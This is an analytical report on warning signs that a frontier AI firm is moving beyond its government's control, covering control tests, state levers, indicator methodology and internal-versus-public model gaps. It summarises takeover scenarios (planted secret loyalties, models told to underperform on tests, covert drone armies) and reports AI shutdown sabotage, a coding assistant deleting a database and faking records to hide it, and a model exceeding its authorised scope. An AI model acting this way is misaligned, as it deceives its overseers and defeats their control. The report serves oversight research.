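# Warning signs that an AI firm is moving beyond its government's control

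## What it means for a state to control an AI firm

A frontier AI firm is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Building a leading one takes so many specialised chips and so much electricity that only a handful of companies can afford it, and a model that led the field a year ago is usually ordinary now. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the three American firms with a clear lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also developing frontier models, as are DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

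The host state of such a firm is the state whose law, courts and police can directly reach its headquarters, staff and main assets. For the three leading firms, that is the United States. Other governments also have some power over them. Singh and Reuel (2025) point out in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that the European Union can fine very large online platforms up to 6 per cent of annual turnover. But European officers cannot arrest an executive in California or seize a data centre in Texas, whereas American officers with a warrant can.

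People don't normally ask whether a state controls a company on its own soil. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces public interest in the question to early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over military uses of AI and people began to ask when a government would decide that an AI firm is too important to leave in private hands. This report covers the reverse worry, that a firm might grow too powerful for the government to direct.

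### A test of control

A state controls an AI firm only as long as it can get a lawful final order obeyed in time, without consequences it is unwilling to accept. This definition is narrower than common usage, which covers anything from outright ownership to a phone call from a minister, but it works better for judging a firm.

"Lawful" rules out demands that the government has no authority to make; a firm that defeats one in court is still subject to the state's law. "Final" means that no court has suspended the order and no remaining appeal could. How much time the state has depends on the harm. An order to withdraw a dangerous model does little good if the firm obeys a year later. An order can also be too damaging to enforce, as well as too expensive. A government may have enough police to close a data centre but leave it open because its own hospitals or air defences run on the computers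 inside. By this test, that government has lost control even though nobody has broken a law.

The test is whether a state is able to control a firm, and a state can lose that ability long before it tries to use it. A state that waited for a firm to defy an order would discover the loss late, which is why this report looks for earlier signs.

The best test of such control so far came at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter telling it to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the firm had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Fable 5 was unavailable within hours, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.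 Anthropic complied but disagreed, calling the security flaw at issue narrow and objecting that it had seen no detailed written case, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The note also describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

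The state passed the test easily. Anthropic complied before any court had reviewed the directive, which is more than the test requires, and the government lost little, since Anthropic's other models stayed on sale and rival products were readily available. It was also an easy case because the models were on public sale, so officials knew they existed and anyone could check online that they had been withdrawn. Neither would be true of a model that a firm used only internally.

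A country can pass the test and still be unsafe. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow Max Weber in defining power as getting one's way despite resistance, and set three conditions for the extreme case: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A president with perfectly obedient AI firms might meet all three conditions, while a firm beyond its government's reach might meet only the first. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar name both heads of state and AI executives among the people most likely to seize power with AI's help.

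Nor does a firm's gain have to be the state's loss. Singh and Reuel sort the dealings between states and AI firms into four modes, with a case for each:

- The state strengthens firms, as when the second Trump administration cut regulation and backed the Stargate data-centre programme.
- The state constrains firms, as the European Union does with its digital and AI legislation.
- A firm strengthens the state. DeepSeek's models serve Chinese surveillance and censorship.
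- A firm undermines the state. Their example is Meta, whose platforms carried Russian interference into American elections.

A state and an AI firm can have several kinds of relationship at once, so the firm's size alone is little evidence of whether the state controls it. Singh and Reuel also warn that an apparent loss of state power may be a delay while governments adapt.

### The levers and what they need

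A lever is a means by which the state can make the firm act or stop.

| Lever | What the state can do with it | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Courts and police | Forbid, fine, search, arrest | Evidence of a breach, and investigators who understand it |
| Licences and export controls | Block a release or exclude groups of users | Knowledge that a model exists and what it can do |
| Procurement | Write conditions into contracts, or cancel them | Another supplier |
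| Tax | Raise the firm's costs, audit its books | Reliable accounts, and a budget that can do without the money |
| Chips, power and land | Withhold hardware, grid connections or permits | Knowledge of where the firm computes, and readiness to slow growth |
| Emergency powers | Compel reports or production, take over facilities | Staff who could run what the state takes, and the will to go that far |

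Some of these levers have less legal force than they appear to. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a "voluntary" review of frontier models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the president had no choice, because courts would quickly stop a permit system that Congress had not authorised. Firms have gone along anyway. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners vetted by the government, though RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the firm's hope that such a process would not become "the long-term default". The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, calls the result de facto licensing and reads the June directive against Anthropic as an implicit threat to other firms. That may well be right, but compliance with a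 request under threat is poor evidence of whether firms would obey a final order. It shows that they fear the government, but not what they would do if they no longer feared it.

A state's physical means of control are similarly limited. Singh and Reuel suggest that a state could cut AI firms off from the grid, or threaten to. They cite a forecast that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double the present amount, and this dependence on electricity makes firms very vulnerable. In the United States, however, private companies own much of the grid, so the government would have to work through regulators and courts.

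In an emergency, a president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to steer industry for national defence. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* finds powers in three of the Act's titles that could apply to AI. President Biden used one of these powers in a 2023 order that made developers report on their training runs, their security and their possession of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. President Trump repealed the order in 2025. Other parts of the Act help industry, such as Title III, which offers loans, guarantees and subsidies, according to the Mercatus Center. Prosecutors are also becoming better equipped. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that the Justice Department formed an AI task force in November 2026 and issued guidance in December on judging companies' AI compliance programmes.

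To use any of the six levers, a state must know what the firm has, employ staff who can assess it, have a substitute supplier, and be willing to act.

The June order was partly an attempt by the government to learn about developers' models. Under it, the National Security Agency tests models for cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark, and the government gets access to the strongest ones 30 days before the developer gives them to other trusted partners. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that a leaked draft had allowed 90 days. The scheme relies on developers to come forward, and the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so a model kept for internal use may never fall within them. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models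 it covers.

A government needs its own experts to interpret what it learns about an AI firm. The main question in the June dispute was a technical one about how serious the flaw was. Without experts, a government must either take the firm's word on such questions or act without knowing the answer. Signatories of the White House's AI accord have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, with board committees to review compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This could help, although the firms would still choose the auditors.

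The June directive caused the government little disruption because a substitute for Fable 5 was available. If the army or the tax office had run on Fable 5 alone, the Commerce Department's directive would have shut down part of the government's own operations.

Of the things a state needs to control an AI firm, the will to do so is the hardest to observe. Just Security describes the 2026 arrangement as a bargain in which the White House gains influence over the technology and the leading firms gain official standing and protection from smaller competitors. Officials whose own success depends on a firm's success have less reason to give it an unwelcome order.

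### The five signs

Five observable things bear on these needs.

- *A gap between internal and public models.* Officials cannot give orders about a model they do not know of. The gap also hurts their judgement, since an inspector with weaker AI tools may miss what a stronger system can conceal.
- *Government dependence on one vendor.* This removes the substitute and raises the price of every order.
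- *Refusal of legal demands.* A refused demand for information costs the state knowledge at once. If nothing happens to the firm, officials have less will the next time. Of the five, this sign comes closest to reading the test directly.
- *A rising share of national compute and output.* Fewer rivals have the capacity to take over the firm's work, and ministers have more reason to fear the economic damage from enforcement.
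- *Officials moving into the firm.* The state loses people able to judge the technology, and those who stay may hesitate to offend a future employer.

### How a firm could get out of reach

Each of these could worsen slowly for years without a dramatic event. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes how several could fail together.

Cotra first argues that societies will need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need it, because AI systems now find security holes faster than people can patch them. She expects the same to happen with fraud, propaganda and armed drones, until every military depends on AI for protection against the others.

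The leading firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have stayed within a few months of each other for a couple of years. Cotra argues that AI may soon do much of the work of AI research, and a few months will then contain far more progress. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and research becomes ten times faster for everyone (an illustrative figure, since Cotra gives none). The follower, still three months behind, would then lack what used to be thirty months of progress. The real gap would be wider, because the leader would get the faster research first.

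At that point the firm can sell its best system, in which case the police and army come to rely on one company for protection, even against that company's own AI. If the firm has trained the system to put the chief executive above the law, Cotra says, the government is in effect staffed by double agents. Or the firm can keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military. To prevent both outcomes, she proposes requiring firms to sell whatever models they use internally and to train those models to obey the law rather than the company.

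Some steps in Cotra's argument are better supported than others. The need for AI in defence is already visible in software security but is a forecast elsewhere. The leading firms are closely matched as of mid-2026, which counts against her conclusion for as long as it lasts. The argument therefore depends on how sharply research accelerates, as Cotra acknowledges. She sees "a good chance" of a runaway lead if events move fast, but calls the private weapons programme only plausible.

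Her essay only briefly covers how a lead turns into power. Forethought's longer account attributes this to exclusive access, which narrows in two stages. First, the number of frontier projects shrinks as costs rise and the front-runner pulls away. Then, inside the winning project, security rules restrict the strongest capabilities to a few people, while AI replaces the researchers who used to need them. A chief executive who claims an exemption from those rules could end up commanding a vast AI workforce with hardly any human witnesses. People outside the firm might not notice, because the law (as of April 2025) did not require firms to disclose what their internal models could do, and an executive could instruct a model to do badly on tests.

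From there, Forethought sees several routes to a seizure of power. The executive could plant secret loyalties in AI that the military later buys, or use superior hacking skills to capture the state's autonomous weapons. The firm could also build its own force, fast and in secret, even if the government had no military AI. In one of the report's scenarios, the state seems to fail the test of control. A company has automated its staff and built a huge base of factories and robots. When the government moves to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones.

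All of this assumes AI that beats top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, which Forethought describes as far beyond the systems of 2025. Several accounts describe developers seizing control, but they provide little independent support for one another. For instance, 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* says it is based largely on the Forethought paper.

### The objection from force and territory

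Many people will doubt that an AI firm could escape its government's control, and they have good grounds. The state has soldiers, police and courts, and the firm cannot move its buildings out of their reach. The state can also act through the firm's suppliers. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia took 83 per cent of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A government that can give orders to these four American companies can cut most AI developers off from computing power without entering their offices. Google is the awkward case because it both supplies computing capacity and develops frontier AI. If one firm had to close, competitors only months behind it would remain. Singh and Reuel quote the scholar Susana Coroado's view that big technology companies will not replace states,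 because economic power neither aims at political power nor can substitute for it. She adds that such companies may still capture or ignore political institutions.

History and the events of June 2026 both support the objection. Forethought accepts that today anyone raising a private army would be noticed and shut down long before it mattered. The objection would lose its force only if some of its premises stopped being true.

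A state's control over an AI firm depends partly on noticing a military build-up in time. Such build-ups are visible because they take many people many months, and people talk. If AI and robots did the design and manufacturing, the state would lose that protection.

State control also requires that the state's ability to use force not depend on the firm. Soldiers can occupy a data centre, but they are less useful if their communications, drones and intelligence run on models that the firm supplies or can break into.

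The objection also assumes that rivals stay close to the leading firm. A state can seize the machines on its territory, but that doesn't mean it can do without them. If a competitor is nearly as good, closing the leader is an inconvenience. If the leader is years ahead, closing it could leave the country open to foreign AI that nobody else can stop.

Finally, courts and armies act only when someone asks them to, and a government may never ask if it shares in the firm's profits or if many of its officials have close ties to the firm.

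These premises mostly held in 2026, which is compatible with Cotra's argument because it concerns a later period when some of them fail. The disagreement is about how quickly a lead could open. If AI progress stays gradual, the state can see a lead opening and respond, perhaps through soft nationalisation, in which it increasingly directs a firm that remains privately owned. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a corporate takeover, but worried about nationalisation too. If the lead opens within a few months, a government that starts preparing only then will probably be late.

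### Where the list comes from

These five signs come from works written for other purposes, and nobody has published them as a tested set. Cotra and Forethought raise the concern about models that stay inside the firm, and Forethought also advises militaries to buy AI from several providers. Stead and Hobbs discuss dependence on AI systems and the concentration of computing power. Their mention of corporate capture of governance bodies is the closest any of these works comes to counting officials who change sides. Singh and Reuel list refusal to comply with government orders among the ways firms weaken states, and suggest comparing AI firms' revenue with national output.

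None of the four works combines the signs into a score, and Singh and Reuel list the lack of quantitative metrics first among their limitations. There seems to be no validated index anywhere. Validating one would require cases in which a state had lost control of an AI firm, and there is no known case. The nearest historical parallel in this literature is the British East India Company, which had a private army and collected taxes, though largely on another continent.

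## What makes a sign worth watching

Intelligence services have spent decades watching for events that are rare or have never happened, using a method called indications and warning. Analysts take an event they fear, work out what would have to happen before it, and watch for those things. Cynthia Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), traces the method to the late 1940s, when the Soviet blockade of Berlin and similar crises led American officials to start listing what a foreign power might do before going to war. An indicator is an item on such a list, for example an army requisitioning trains, and an indication is evidence that the army is doing it.

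Grabo worked on strategic warning for the US Department of Defense for 30 years. She recounts that an interagency Watch Committee began meeting weekly after North Korea's attack on the South surprised Washington in June 1950, and that it lasted until 1975. Despite decades of practice, a research monograph from National Intelligence University (2024) found little agreement inside the American intelligence community on what warning is, and no underlying theory of how to do it.

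### From a feared event to a watch list

Choosing warning signs starts with describing a path to the event. *Combating Surprise* (2022), an article published by the CIA, advises analysts to set out the earlier steps or conditions that would lead to it. *A Framework for Cyber Indications and Warning* (2018), written by the American intelligence association INSA for people defending computer networks, calls for at least two paths per threat, the most likely and the most dangerous. For an AI firm, one path might start with ministries adopting its models. Contracts with rivals would then lapse, staff would forget how to do the work without the models, and eventually no minister would dare to order them switched off.

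Analysts then list what an observer would see at each step, such as a record of a lapsed contract or of a ministry's plea to leave its supplier alone. INSA drops any indicator likely to appear in several scenarios, because it would not show which one is under way.

Each remaining indicator needs a baseline (its normal level) and a threshold at which somebody must respond. Baselines matter most when change is slow. Analysts who cover one subject for years can miss the significance of small steps, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), which recommends indicators as a remedy. Thresholds need to be set in advance because people will not agree on them later. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a planning session at which American officers tried to define an unmistakable sign of approaching war. Each officer offered a definition that the others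 disputed, and after more than 90 minutes the argument was still getting angrier.

Somebody also has to collect the information. INSA wants every indicator to have at least one source and a rule for how fast to report it. In the example above, procurement officers could report each quarter how long every ministry would need to replace the firm's models.

Finally, the list needs regular review, because threats change and old indicators stop working. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues against sorting warnings into successes and failures. A reviewer can ask separately whether anyone saw the sign, whether they passed it on, and whether the person in charge believed them. Grabo thinks a warning is useless unless it convinces the decision-maker, and she blames most past failures on poor analysis rather than missing information.

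### From AI systems to AI firms

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies this method to AI. It covers AI systems that escape human control, not firms that escape government control. It defines loss of control as a system straying so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. The paper proposes seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and a scale of warning levels from 0 (nothing observed) to 5 (controls have failed and harm is widespread).

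One passage that comes close to the question of firms and states compares AI to the Soviet political system and distinguishes two ways of losing control. People lost control *to* the system as they gradually gave up property and free speech to the party. There was also a loss of control *of* the system, as its leaders came to maintain it for its own sake. A government that grows dependent on an AI firm likewise loses control *to* it, and a watch list covering only defiance would miss this.

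Much else carries over, including the distinction between what to watch for and what has been seen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect control to slip gradually and worry that by level 4 a dangerous system may already be widely used. A government that waits for strong evidence about a firm also risks acting too late.

Researchers can run an AI system many times and count what it does. In one experiment that the report cites, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. A company's history happens only once, so Level 1 on the scale, where the behaviour appears only in laboratories and controlled tests, has no real equivalent for a firm. A firm also has lawyers, lobbyists and legitimate reasons for secrecy, so there are more possible innocent explanations for the same conduct.

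The warning levels also show how hard it is to set thresholds in words. The report describes a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, then created over 4,000 fake user records to cover it up. As an isolated incident in ordinary use, this fits level 2. But the report links the behaviour to three of its indicators, and the case involved concealment and real damage. All of these features appear in the description of level 4. The report takes no position on the current level. A scale for AI firms would need numbers, or at least a clear rule on whether meeting one condition is enough to reach a level.

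### Four tests, and how to measure the most important

A sign is worth watching if it does well on four tests:

- It separates the hypotheses, meaning that it is more likely if the state is losing control than if it is not.
- It appears early enough for the state to act.
- Someone outside the firm can see it.
- The firm cannot cheaply hide or fake it.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on how well a sign separates the hypotheses. It is the probability of seeing the sign if control is being lost, divided by the probability of seeing it if control is not being lost. A ratio of 1 means the sign is worthless as evidence, however alarming it looks. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

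odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government is losing control of an AI firm in 20 of 1,000 cases. The prior, the probability before anyone looks for a sign, is then 2 per cent. Suppose also that a sign appears in 60 per cent of the cases where control is being lost and 30 per cent of the others, a ratio of 2. It will appear in 12 of the 20 bad cases and 294 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 12 of the 306 alarms are real, so seeing the sign raises the probability from 2 per cent to about 4 per cent.

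Suppose a different sign also appears in 60 per cent of the bad cases but in only 3 per cent of the harmless ones, a ratio of 20. There are still 12 real alarms but only about 29 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is real rises to about 29 per cent.

Both signs appear in the same share of bad cases, but the second is far better evidence because it rarely appears when nothing is wrong. An analyst who asks only whether a firm escaping control would behave this way will therefore give too much weight to common behaviour. Even the better sign produces more false alarms than real ones, because firms rarely escape control. If that sign is absent, the probability that the firm is escaping control falls to about 0.8 per cent, which is somewhat reassuring but does not prove safety.

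Grabo also recommends Bayes' theorem because analysts tend to discount evidence that contradicts their views, and using the theorem requires them to weigh each item separately. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several signs is valid only if analysts count each shared cause once.

### Time, visibility and disguise

Grabo distinguishes strategic warning, which comes early enough for countermeasures, from tactical warning, which comes when the attack has begun or nobody can call it back. The amount of warning a state needs depends on the slowest response it would have to make. If a ministry would take 18 months to replace a vendor, a sign that appears six months before the crisis is too late for the replacement, though it may leave time for a court order.

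Whether a sign is visible depends on who is looking. The Pentagon's definition of warning intelligence, which INSA quotes, covers only foreign developments, and American law limits how intelligence agencies can monitor domestic companies. So the agencies most practiced at this work are poorly placed to watch an American AI firm. Most of the watching falls to people who don't think of themselves as warning analysts, such as procurement officers and judges.

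Grabo's comparison of military and political signs helps explain which signs are hard to disguise. An army preparing to attack has to move troops and supplies, which outsiders can count. It has to take few political steps, and those it does take are ambiguous and easy to fake. Similarly, an AI firm that wants a much larger computing base has to obtain chips, buildings and electricity, and it will struggle to hide them. But it can easily describe a powerful internal model as an unfinished experiment, much as armies have passed off deployments as exercises. A firm that is raising money has a reason to do the opposite and exaggerate what its unreleased models can do.

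The table applies the four tests to the five signs. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Sign | Separates the hypotheses? | Early enough? | Who can see it? | Hard to hide or fake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between internal and public models | Partly. Every developer has some gap, so only an unusually wide or growing one means much | Yes, if anyone sees it | Staff; auditors with access; intelligence agencies, for models the firm submits | No. The firm can stay silent or make a model underperform in tests |
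| Government dependence on one vendor | Partly. Governments also depend on obedient suppliers | Yes. It usually builds over years | Procurement officers; government auditors; the public, where contracts are published | Mostly. The government holds the contracts, but use through subcontractors is harder to trace |
| Refusal of legal demands | Weakly while the firm appeals, strongly if it disobeys an order in force | Often late | Courts; the officials who made the demand; the public, if the case is open | Mostly. A firm can still pass off refusal as delay |
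| Rising share of national compute and output | Weakly. Successful firms grow whether or not the state controls them | Yes | The public, from accounts and planning records; auditors | Compute yes, output less so, because accounting choices affect it |
| Officials moving into the firm | Weakly. Officials join many industries | Yes | The public, from career records; staff | Mostly. Informal advisory work is easier to hide |

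None of the five signs passes every test. A firm disobeying an order in force is by far the best evidence, but it may come after the state has lost its other options. The capability gap could give the earliest warning of a runaway lead, but the firm's own employees are best able to see it. Whether a government learns about it depends on auditors having real access and employees being able to report safely.

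Dependence on one vendor is the best of the three signs overall, because a government can measure it from its own records without the firm's cooperation, and it matters whatever the firm intends. The other two signs are easy to see but prove little on their own, so they are more useful for deciding which firms to examine more closely.

### Thresholds without a base rate

The 2 per cent prior in the example was invented, and no better figure is available because there is no base rate (how often an event happens in a group of similar cases) to draw on. A bank can estimate how many borrowers will default because many have done so before. No frontier AI firm is known to have moved beyond its government's control, and these firms have only a few years of history.

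A clean record this short rules out very little. If eight firms had each operated for five years without a loss of control, those 40 firm-years would still be consistent with a true risk as high as about 7 per cent per firm per year (at 95 per cent confidence). Even that limit assumes that the firms are independent and that future years will resemble past ones, whereas the main argument for worrying about AI firms is that future years will be different.

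The choice of prior makes a huge difference to the result:

| Prior | After a sign with ratio 2 | After a sign with ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 2% | 4% | 29% |
| 10% | 18% | 69% |

A rule such as "act when the probability of losing control reaches 25 per cent" is not much use, because the result depends on the prior, the probability an official assumed before seeing any sign. Faced with the same strong sign, an official who started at 2 per cent would act and one who started at 0.2 per cent would not, and no record could show which of them was right. It is better to set thresholds on things people can measure, such as the months needed to replace a vendor, and to publish the assumed prior alongside any probability.

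The more harm a response would do, the higher its threshold should be. If a response would prevent the loss of control, it is worth making when the probability of that loss exceeds the harm the response would do divided by the harm it would avert. If it would avert 100 times as much harm as it does, the threshold is 1 per cent. Grabo makes the same point with Pearl Harbor. She thinks a judgement in early December 1941 that an attack was even 10 per cent likely would probably have led the navy to disperse its fleet. A demand for information from an AI firm can therefore have a much lower threshold than an order to close its data centres.

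Grabo rejects the idea that analysts should always assume the worst, because false alarms use up resources and make people less likely to heed later warnings. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, so warnings that were correct when issued looked false afterwards. When the attack came on 10 May 1940, the French and Dutch had not alerted their forces. People would soon ignore a government that raised the alarm over every large contract.

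Even successful warnings may never produce a base rate, because if a state acts on a warning and keeps control, the records show no loss and nobody can prove that one was coming. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* says that neither the agency's analysts nor their critics keep a scorecard of successful warnings, so analysts learn mostly from failures. Failures can show how often a sign came before a disaster, but not how often it appeared without one.

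For AI firms, however, it is easier to estimate how often a sign appears among firms that remain under government control than among firms that are moving beyond it. Defence contractors, banks and power companies also hire former officials, fight demands in court and become hard to replace, and most remain under their government's control. Counting how often they do these things would give a rough figure for the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The numerator will remain a judgement until there are cases to count.

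## How to measure the gap between internal and public models

An internal model is one that a firm uses but has not released to the public. Every model starts out this way because its developer has to train and test it before selling it. The length of this stage varies, as does what the firm does with the model in the meantime. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that firms will use their most capable systems in-house first and may never sell some of them. The study was written for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

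An AI firm may have commercial reasons to keep a new model internal. Researchers are its scarcest and most valuable labour. If a model can do part of their work, the firm may gain more by using it to help build the next model than by selling access to it, and secrecy keeps rivals from learning what it can do. The leading firm would then increase its lead. But firms also have a strong incentive to release, because an unsold model earns nothing and customers can switch to a rival that is only months behind. Long waits before release are not new. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023.

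### Three gaps

A firm's capability gap is the difference in ability between its best internal model and the best model that someone else can use. Its size depends on who else is being considered. Customers and ordinary citizens can use the models on sale. A government can buy these too, and may also have early access to unreleased models. A rival firm has its own internal models.

The gap most relevant to state control is the one between the firm and the government. Suppose two firms each keep a powerful model off the market for six months. One lets government evaluators test it from the first week, while the other tells nobody. The public is equally far behind both firms. But officials learn from the tests what the first model can do, so they can forbid a dangerous use, demand better security or start repairing the government's own networks. They would not know to do any of this in response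 to the second model.

Evaluators close only part of the government's gap. A few specialists who may test a model for a month are in a much weaker position than an army or a tax office that can use it every day. An assessor therefore has to ask both whether the state knows what the firm's best model can do and whether the state can use anything as good.

The gap between the firm and its nearest rival is the next most important, because it determines how much the state would lose by shutting the firm down. It also affects what officials know, because when two firms are close, a government that has tested one firm's models can make a fair guess about the other's.

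The gap between the models a firm has and those the public can use matters least for control, but it is the easiest to measure. The gap between the firm and the government is normally no larger, since a government can buy whatever the public can. The exception is when a government stops itself from using the firm's models. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth outlined a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across the government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A complete phase-out would leave most officials with less access to Claude at work than any paying customer has.

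### Days, scores and research

The simplest measure is the number of days between a model's first internal use and its release. An assessor should record when staff first used the model for real work, and when government evaluators, selected partners and the public each got access. The wait before evaluators get access matters more than the wait before public release, because the government remains ignorant of the model until then. Firms can blur the starting date because there is no sharp line between testing a model and using it. A count of days also doesn't distinguish a minor upgrade from a breakthrough.

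Benchmark scores deal with that last problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and the research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many into a single Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the recent rise in the best score at about 15 points a year. If a firm holds every model for four months, the public is always using what the firm had four months ago. The gap is then

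15 points a year × 4/12 of a year = 5 points.

Now suppose AI takes over enough of the research to make progress three times faster. The index rises 45 points a year, and the same four-month hold produces a gap of 15 points. The public is three times as far behind, even though the firm has not changed its release schedule. This is Cotra's argument about calendar time and capability, expressed in points.

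| Length of hold | Gap at 15 points a year | Gap at 45 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | about 1 | about 4 |
| 4 months | 5 | 15 |
| 7 months (as with GPT-4) | about 9 | about 26 |

Another Epoch comparison can be used to check these figures. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A four-month lag has therefore recently meant a larger gap in scores than the trend implies, perhaps because scores jump when leading models are released. It would be safer to estimate that holding a model back for four months creates a gap of 5 to 8 points, or 15 to 24 points if progress became three times as fast.

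A serious drawback of using this index to track internal models is that outsiders can score only the models they can test. If firms waited longer to release their models, the public index would flatten even as internal progress continued, which would look just like a slowdown in AI. An evaluator with access to the internal models can avoid this problem by giving them and the public models the same tests, with the same tools and computing time. The evaluator should also switch off the safeguards, because a model that refuses a task can appear unable to do it.

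The third measure is the share of the firm's own research that unreleased models do. It is the hardest to obtain but the most useful for forecasting, because research done by these models could speed up progress and turn a short delay in release into a large gap. Existing figures are poor substitutes. Stix and colleagues cite a 2024 report that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, but writing code is only part of research, and a publicly available model might have written it.

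A better figure would be the share of the firm's experiments, weighted by computing time, that unreleased models designed or ran. Inspectors could also ask for a trial in which some teams work with public models only. If those teams take twice as long as the others, the internal models are doubling the speed of the work, whatever share of the code those models write.

### The record of 2026

Internal models were already well ahead of public ones before 2026. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) pointed out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in the world's leading student mathematics competition, and would not release it for months. The paper called such hidden systems both America's greatest technological advantage and an overlooked vulnerability.

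The best-documented case of 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, and the firm published its system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks, on 7 April. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of outside notes on the card, gives both dates. In the card, Anthropic said the large increase in capabilities had led it to keep the model off general sale and give it to a limited group of partners for cyber defence.

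The 42 days between those dates amount to less than 2 points on Epoch's trend. Yet Anthropic described the improvement over Claude Opus 4.6, its previous frontier model, as a "striking leap". The gap can therefore be large even when the hold is short, so measuring it takes test scores as well as a count of days. The public hold on Mythos Preview also lasted longer than 42 days, because only the partners got access to the model when the system card was published.

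On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators authorised. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written with another unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

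The most famous result came from Anthropic. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician there, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with an internal version of Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable version of the proof.

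Two groups certified the proof a day later: the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains a library of mathematics written in it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement, which expresses full confidence in the result. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of a file, but not that this claim is the Riemann Hypothesis. The reviewers therefore used two more tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

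The certificate covers the classical hypothesis but does not mention the more general version that Alpöge also claims. The result is about as secure as machine checking can make it, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize.

The proof is strong evidence of what the internal model can do in mathematics, and much weaker evidence of how far public models lag behind it. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the same hypothesis, though it found a new related result. An internal version then helped prove the hypothesis within about three months. But Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, and nobody has shown that a public model with the same guidance and computing time would have failed.

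The broadest claim about the gap appeared in Axios on 24 November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the two firms' internal debates. They said both firms had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some people at the firms wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

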